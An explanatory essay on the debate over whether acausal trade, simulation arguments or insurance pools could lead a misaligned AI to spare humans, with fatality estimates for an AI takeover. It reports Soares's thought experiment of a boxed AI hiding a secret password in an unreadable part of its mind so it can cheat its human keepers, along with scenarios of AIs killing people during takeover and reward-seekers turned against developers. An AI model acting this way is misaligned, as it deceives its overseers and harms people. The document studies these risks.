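Soares also used entropy, which here measures how widely a probability distribution spreads over the possibilities, to argue against help from distant branches. Suppose a gas was compressed into the corner of a chamber long ago and has since filled the whole chamber. Describing a plausible arrangement of the particles is vastly easier than picking one of the rare arrangements that would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Soares thought the survivors would face the same difficulty. They could simulate plausible AIs, but nearly all of these would never arise in any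 branch of appreciable weight. If their guesses were spread over N bits more than the real distribution, a real AI would find the simulation hypothesis about 2^N times less likely than base reality, and nobody could run enough simulations to make up for that.

Matolcsi replied that the AI is just as ignorant as the simulators. Suppose it knows only that evolved life succeeds at alignment in half of all branches and runs two simulations each time it succeeds. There are then two simulated AIs for every real one, so the AI should give itself a 2/3 chance of being in a simulation. If it then learns that gravity on its planet is 9.8 metres per second squared and that its makers have two eyes, it should stay at 2/3. Such details may be far more typical of real worlds or of simulated ones, but the AI can't tell which, so it should find them equally surprising on either hypothesis.

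Soares and Matolcsi did not convince each other at first. A commenter sided with Soares, arguing that a simulated world takes longer to specify because you have to specify the outer world and then find the simulation inside it. Matolcsi answered that you have to pick out a planet in either case, and that if necessary the simulators could let life evolve on a real planet and watch from space. He then offered to bet $100 on the verdict of one or three judges they both trusted, and Soares accepted, choosing three judges.

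While the two were still drafting the terms of the bet, Soares conceded that his entropy argument was wrong, so the bet never reached the judges. The simulators could wait until some species in their own region was about to launch a misaligned AI and use that as their sample, which would make their distribution close to the real one. Even if the distribution wasn't close, an AI that couldn't tell whether it was simulated should accept the trade, as long as simulated AIs did not predictably want different things from real ones.

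Soares did not accept that this rescued the plan. He argued that if the simulators are watching a real planet, they don't need to hide. They could openly buy the AI's makers from it for one star and give the makers a second, instead of secretly promising the AI two stars for leaving one to its makers. This is the same sale to aliens he had described before, and he still expected the results to be "weird rather than nice", because many buyers would have purposes of their own. He conceded that the share of aliens who would act out of obligation was "not vanishingly small". Matolcsi would still run some artificial simulations, so that an AI that found no friendly aliens within reach would have a reason to behave.

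### An insurance pool

Greenblatt proposed that aliens who had never heard of us could also pay for our survival. He imagined three inhabited planets, each with an independent 50% risk of losing control to an AI. Before they know their fate, all three agree that any survivor will spend up to a thousandth of its resources on paying the other planets' AIs to spare their makers. The pact cuts each species' chance of dying from 1 in 2 to 1 in 8, because they now die only if all three planets lose control.

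Soares compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a grapefruit-sized tumour who asks healthy people to join him in an insurance pool. They might help him out of charity, but not as insurance. Greenblatt replied that the smoker would have been a good risk at age ten, and that agents who reason updatelessly should honour the deal they would have made then, as they would in counterfactual mugging. Soares distrusted a contract that becomes void if a party thinks hard about its own competence. He expected capable civilisations to find better insurance, for example by making a deal with an AI that rogues in their own society might launch.

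Greenblatt thought the pool could consist entirely of civilisations whose prospects look about as poor as ours, so it wouldn't need to fool more capable ones. Even in the worst tenth of the cases in which we fail, he expected more than 0.1% of these civilisations to keep control of their universe, which he thought would easily be enough to save the rest.

Soares then put the proposal into figures, which Greenblatt accepted as a reasonable summary. Each civilisation pledges a millionth of its resources. One in a thousand survives to pay, and the AI's demands for distance, fees and a better price than its other offers use up another factor of a thousand. This leaves

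10^-6 × 10^-3 × 10^-3 = 10^-12

or one trillionth of a universe for the humans. That is still about a trillion star systems.

Soares had three doubts about the calculation. Failures across the pool might be so correlated that hardly anyone would survive to pay, for instance if alignment is simply too hard for any species at our level. Other bidders might offer the AI more. And the aliens might not buy what humans would want. For example, they might give each person freedom and a budget of wishes, which many people would not survive. The first doubt is the most serious, because even a large pledge is worth nothing if nobody is left to honour it. The thousandfold loss already includes some allowance for rival bids.

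The disagreement had narrowed by the end. Greenblatt thought that kindness was more likely than insurance to save humans. Assuming kindness had not already secured most of what insurance could, he put the chance that insurance would matter at about 35% on his own view of the risks and 20% on Soares's. Soares thought the pool would add little to what aliens might do for other reasons. He also gave humans very little credit for any such rescue. Matolcsi had argued that our decision to contribute if we succeed is partly what saves us if we fail, since other civilisations decide in a similar way. Soares likened this to a child who sees a firefighter pull a woman from a burning building and says that anyone that big and strong would do the same.

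### Later proposals

*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) is partly motivated by the problem of correlated failure. If mathematics makes alignment nearly impossible for everyone, no branch can offer anything in exchange for our survival. The paper therefore proposes simulating beings and editing their reasoning about mathematics and logic so that they wrongly conclude they were bound to end up in charge. Those who treat weaker creatures well receive resources in the outer world. A real AI that had apparently proved that humans always lose could not be sure its proof was sound. The chance that it was in such a test might be remote, but it would have to give up only a billionth of the universe.

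Matolcsi replied that an AI in this state of doubt could not guess what the simulators wanted. They might care about octopuses, rocks, or beings that do not exist yet. He mostly stood by his own plan, which would begin with trades between neighbouring branches, such as those that have split since the release of ChatGPT, and only later extend to stranger partners. The proposal's author answered that the AI could be kind to every weaker creature, because the universe has room for all of them. Matolcsi objected that there may not be room if one is vague enough about what counts as an existing agent. His objection is much like Soares's original one about corkscrews, and it applies with more force to this proposal than to trades between neighbouring branches, which at least contain humans whose wishes an AI can study.

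*A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) relies on the threat of loss instead of payment. It would give AIs a worldview called Simulation Theology, in which our world is a simulation run to train humanity, and harming humans may lead the simulator to intervene or end the simulation. Suppose an AI assigns this belief a probability p, thinks a harmful plan has a probability q of provoking the simulator, and places a value L on the simulation continuing. The plan's expected loss is then p × q × L, which the AI must weigh against its gain. According to the framework, even moderate belief can make caution the only rational choice, because the AI can't see how much harm the simulator will tolerate. This might work on an AI that values its own survival. But a paperclip maximiser that cares only about paperclips in base reality would lose little if a simulation ended, so L would be small.

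*Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*, a February 2026 post that links to Matolcsi's, raised the question for another kind of AI. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* treats such a response as a danger. The AIs it discusses seek things like reward or continued deployment, and many of them take few resources to satisfy. Other AIs, or people trying to take power, might therefore turn them against their developers, perhaps with "remote incentives" that require no access to the AI project. Greenblatt made a related point in 2024, warning that a CDT agent moved by simulation arguments might lose everything to whoever exploited it first. An AI that would spare humans because distant simulators promised it a reward might also harm them if offered a larger one.

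## How the post is used as a warning against comforting escapes

Soares thinks most of these hopes come from the same mistake. People start with an ending they would like, such as humans living happily alongside a paperclip maximiser, and then look for a reason why the AI would allow it. He advises them to ask first what would get the AI more paperclips.

Soares shows the difference with another story about the AI in the box. This AI wants to cheat the humans who hold the key, but it also wants any aliens it meets later to trust it. So it hides a password, "potato", in a part of its mind that humans can't read. An alien superintelligence finds the password and sees that the AI cooperates with anyone able to find it. The humans never notice, so the AI can cheat them and still trade with the aliens. Soares says he thought of this trick in five seconds by asking how the AI could get more paperclips.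 He is less sure how far an AI would go with it, because hidden parts might put off aliens who could barely follow its reasoning even without them.

Soares also wants people to identify the hard step in a plan. In the bargain with the boxed AI, that step is turning the person's English words into a test that the AI can apply to its own plans. Until someone has done that, Soares writes, "you don't have a hard SF story, you have a fantasy story". He also recommends leaving out any step that adds nothing. He suggests that people who hope distant civilisations will buy humanity an asteroid talk instead about nearby aliens buying scans of human brains, which requires no acausal trade and makes it easier to see that the hope depends on the aliens being nice.

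Soares warns twice that it would be "suicidal" to treat his lists of obstacles as complete. He had written down all the points he could think of in five minutes and shown them to Yudkowsky, who quickly added two more. He also expects the real failure to be earlier and more embarrassing than these scenarios suggest. Much of the essay is about whether an AI would honour a bargain, but he thinks people will probably launch a paperclip maximiser because they can't stop themselves, before anyone has tried to bargain with it.

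### The think-first exercise

Soares pauses twice to let readers think for themselves. While discussing the boxed AI, he asks them to guess the next obstacles to a bargain and post their lists in the comments behind spoiler tags. Later he suggests spending five minutes thinking about how an AI could tell that it had reached base reality.

One commenter offered some "bad ideas babble" and guessed that the AI would be the better negotiator. Another worked out that the part of the AI that gives people what they want would have to share their values, and asked why someone who could recognise such code would not write it herself. That is close to Soares's conclusion about devils and angels. A third asked what would count as breaking the deal, thought that spelling this out would be about as hard as building a friendly AI, and wondered whether someone might deliberately cause the deal to break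 down. Soares does not list that last obstacle, so this comment supports his warning that the list was incomplete.

The warning is less useful against a mistake that several people share. In the 2024 dispute, Soares answered one of Matolcsi's puzzles with the entropy argument, which he later withdrew. He hid the answer, hoping that someone outside MIRI would reach it independently. A participant who had already read it said that their own answer would have been close.

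### Readers who rely on the essay and readers who answer it

LessWrong's moderators curated the essay in 2022 as one of the site's best posts. The moderators explained in their notice that people easily get confused in this part of decision theory, and that an explicit account of how it applies to negotiating with AIs was helpful. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, called it one of the best posts on an important topic and said he had linked many people to it. Readers also quote it in arguments. In the comments on Soares's 2023 follow-up, *But why would the AI kill us?*, a critic brought up what other powerful beings might do for humans. Another commenter replied with long passages from the earlier essay and added that people rely on helpful aliens once they have given up on solving the problem themselves.

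People who propose new schemes often feel they have to answer Soares first. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* says its author "fully understood 99%" of the essay, and explains that Soares's objections don't apply when the simulators alter mathematics and logic. Matolcsi considered calling his own post "Contra Soares on simulation arguments".

In an early reply, posted in October 2022, Noosphere89 argued that logical decision theory could still get people good things from a misaligned AI. The reply ended up with a score of −7 and eight comments. Noosphere89's main argument was that an infinite universe contains infinitely many successful humanities and infinitely many misaligned AIs, so the two sides would bargain as equals and each get half. Interstice replied that dividing infinities this way gives no definite answer, and that the two sides can be given unequal weights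 even if there are infinitely many of both. This seems right, because if one civilisation in a million succeeds, a large region of an infinite universe still has about a million failures for each success, even though the universe contains infinitely many successes.

Noosphere89 also had a better argument. Research on eliciting latent knowledge aims to make an AI report what it really knows, and Noosphere89 hoped it would stop an AI from fooling people into a deal. This addresses Soares's main objection to bargaining, but none of the comments discussed it; four were about infinity and four about keeping an AI in a box.

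### Whether Soares answers the best version of the hope

Greenblatt accepts that decision theory won't get humans a large fraction of the universe, but objects that the people Soares was answering hoped for much less. Eden's tweet was about a few stars or galaxies, and Greenblatt thinks a misaligned AI is fairly likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what living humans want. Partway through the essay, Soares starts arguing about half the universe instead. Greenblatt thinks Soares almost concedes small shares when he returns to them near the end, but does not change his conclusion.

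Matolcsi complains that Soares refutes weak versions of the simulation argument and leaves out the strongest, in which humans who solved alignment elsewhere offer their own planets in trade. Soares had discussed that version with interstice in the comments, and Matolcsi was baffled by the omission. The complaint is slightly too strong, because the essay mentions aliens with so much matter to spare that they might build "great paperclip-piles" to save a few species. But Soares says little about them and spends far longer on proposals that are easier to refute, such as offering the AI part of what it has just handed over.

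Greenblatt suggested that in cases like this, someone who refutes bad arguments for a view should mention that better ones exist and should not present the refutation as strong evidence against the view.

Soares's own advice supports this. Matolcsi's plan starts from what the AI would gain, as Soares recommends. Planners are wise to assume that they have missed something, since a single overlooked obstacle may defeat a plan. But a forecast that an AI will spare nobody may also fail, because the forecaster overlooked one reason for sparing people. The habits the essay recommends are therefore good for planners, but they don't justify near-certainty that humans will get nothing.

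### Whether trade changes what people should do now

Habryka defended the essay in the comments on Matolcsi's post. He agreed that trade between branches might work, but he called it a multiplier on whatever success alignment brings. Humans who build an aligned AI might give up a galaxy to save a planet in another branch. They would then have less than before, spread over more branches, and if no branch had an aligned AI, there would be no humans to make the trade. So he thought the best thing to do now was still to make an aligned AI more likely. He considered it more important to refute the bad arguments, because those were the ones meant to change what people do.

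Matolcsi answered that about half the essay is about hopes that don't affect present action either, such as rescue by friends elsewhere in the multiverse. Greenblatt doubted that many people who care about AI safety were pursuing such schemes. He thought the essay's main effect was to convince readers that the AI would kill everyone despite decision theory. If so, it needs to address the best opposing argument, whether or not that argument changes anyone's plans.

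The multiplier defence works well for people who, like Habryka, mostly care about how much of the universe is put to good use. It works less well for people who mainly want those alive today to survive. Suppose that p is the chance that alignment succeeds, and s is the chance that humans survive if it fails, perhaps because someone pays the AI. Their overall chance of survival is then

p + (1 − p)s

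Let p be the chance that alignment succeeds and s the chance that we survive if it fails. If s stays fixed, raising p by one percentage point raises the overall chance of survival by 1 − s points. With s at 50%, alignment work does half as much for survival as it would if failure always meant death. It is still worth doing, but other problems may deserve more attention than they otherwise would. *Knight Lee's Shortform* makes a similar point about the popular view that a misaligned AI would have a tiny amount of kindness. People who expect to survive such an AI may give the danger a lower priority and focus on other goals, such as making sure that China doesn't win.

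### What it would cost an AI to spare people

Whether anyone would spare humans depends partly on how much they would have to give up to do so. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a completely indifferent AI would kill humans. It could use living things as fuel, and the Earth would freeze if the AI enclosed the sun to collect energy. The AI would also have a reason to stop people from building a rival superintelligence.

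Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied that Soares should have estimated how much the AI would gain by killing people. His own guess was between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Most of the gain would come from speed, because building industry as fast as possible would wreck the climate, and keeping the Earth habitable might delay the AI by about a month. He said humanity would happily spend more than a trillionth of its resources (about $100 a year) on many goals, including helping aliens and treating fictional characters well. With so little to gain, even a very slight preference for or against human survival would matter more to the AI than the extra resources. He thought Soares had not addressed whether an AI would have such a preference.

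Matolcsi also worked out how much of the reachable universe would be lost to a delay. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that about one five-billionth of it passes out of reach each year. An AI might also lose territory to expanding alien civilisations, but Matolcsi thinks the nearest are probably at least 100 million light years away, so a year's delay would lose at most about one part in 100 million. If the 8 billion people now alive divided the reachable universe equally, 80 of them could cover that loss with their shares.

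Habryka thought a delay would also risk the AI's victory, since another hostile AI might appear in the extra year. A commenter on the 2023 essay had argued that an AI could prevent this by assigning several superintelligent guards to every human, which would take few resources compared with keeping the humans alive. Another commenter thought Soares's argument was invalid but his conclusion was right, because every constraint on how the AI uses the Earth increases the resources it must give up to spare people.

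Conflict is a more serious problem. Christiano himself thought a takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. Moving a few days faster gains almost nothing for AIs as a whole, but it may let one AI take a much larger share than its rivals. A weak AI might also kill people if it had no other way to be sure of winning. Matolcsi concedes that offering AIs planets would not prevent this. He thinks an AI that expected to receive them would have no reason to bomb Papua New Guinea, but it might still bomb the United States if that helped it take over.

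Soares did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could gain a decisive lead quickly. He also thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But he expected such an AI to replace people with an imitation that suited it better, and he counted that as killing them.

In September 2025 Greenblatt gave more detailed estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half of all people to die, and he puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight reason to keep people alive, either because they cared or because someone offered them something in return. He gives a 20% chance that this reason would not be enough, for instance because the AIs were racing each other. Multiplying 0.85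 by 0.8 gives about a 70% chance that a slight reason exists and is enough to protect people from the AIs' industrial expansion.

He puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%, after allowing for AIs that have stronger reasons to spare people or no wish to expand quickly. He adds about 4% for AIs that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, and 5% for extinction during the takeover itself. Even if humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die.

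A commenter on these notes gave an AI at most a 10–15% chance of having even a slight reason to spare people. Another critic thought an AI was unlikely to kill about half of humanity and then stop, because people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight back, and the AI would then either lose or have a reason to kill the rest. This critic expected about 89% of people to die after a takeover. All these figures are rough guesses and change easily. One commenter on Soares's 2023 essay first gave a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered it to 20%.

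### Whether to say that everyone will die

Critics had been objecting to claims like "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" for some time before Yudkowsky and Soares made it the title of their 2025 book. In 2024, Matolcsi complained that the two men tell parents there is more than a 90% chance that AI will kill their children. He thinks that if they also believe people could greatly reduce that chance by pledging a billionth of humanity's future resources, but would rather use those resources for something else, they should say so. He respects people who care only about the total good in the universe, as long as they don't also appeal to parents' fears.

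A commenter on the 2023 essay had made the harsher charge that falsely telling people they will almost certainly die would be "deceptive rhetoric", because most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the galaxies. The commenter compared it to climate activists saying that a missed emissions target will soon kill everyone.

Soares replied that he found some exotic afterlives plausible, such as aliens restoring the dead. But most people say they believe in an afterlife and still warn their friends about lethal dangers without mentioning it. In 2024 he compared the demand for a caveat to telling someone to wear a seat belt and adding that death may turn out to be impossible. He is often happy to mention that aliens might buy people's brain scans, but he refuses to add this to every warning. He agreed that he should not say humanity will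 die if he means that it will be confined to the solar system, but he thought that outcome unlikely.

The seat-belt comparison is a fair answer to people who want a caveat about resurrection, but not to Christiano or Greenblatt, who think that many people may go on living. Soares disagrees about how likely that is, but his view is a weak basis for telling the public that everyone will die. He said in 2023 that he had not thought about the question in great depth, because he mostly cares about making the future of the universe wonderful.

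Habryka thought "literally everyone you know dies" described a takeover more accurately than anything that relied on trades across the multiverse. He joked that he could win any argument by the critics' method. If someone predicted rapid progress in AI, he could promise to simulate many Earths where progress was slow, and say that people would almost certainly experience slow progress. Greenblatt replied that the payments he had in mind would save people in the ordinary sense, in base reality. He suggested saying that a takeover would probably kill billions and would be an irreversible mistake even if it did not. Habryka thought this made the danger sound far too small, since a few billion deaths amount to "a few decades of population growth", while a takeover would destroy humanity's whole future. Greenblatt added that a takeover would end humanity's control over its future even if someone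 paid the AI to let people live.
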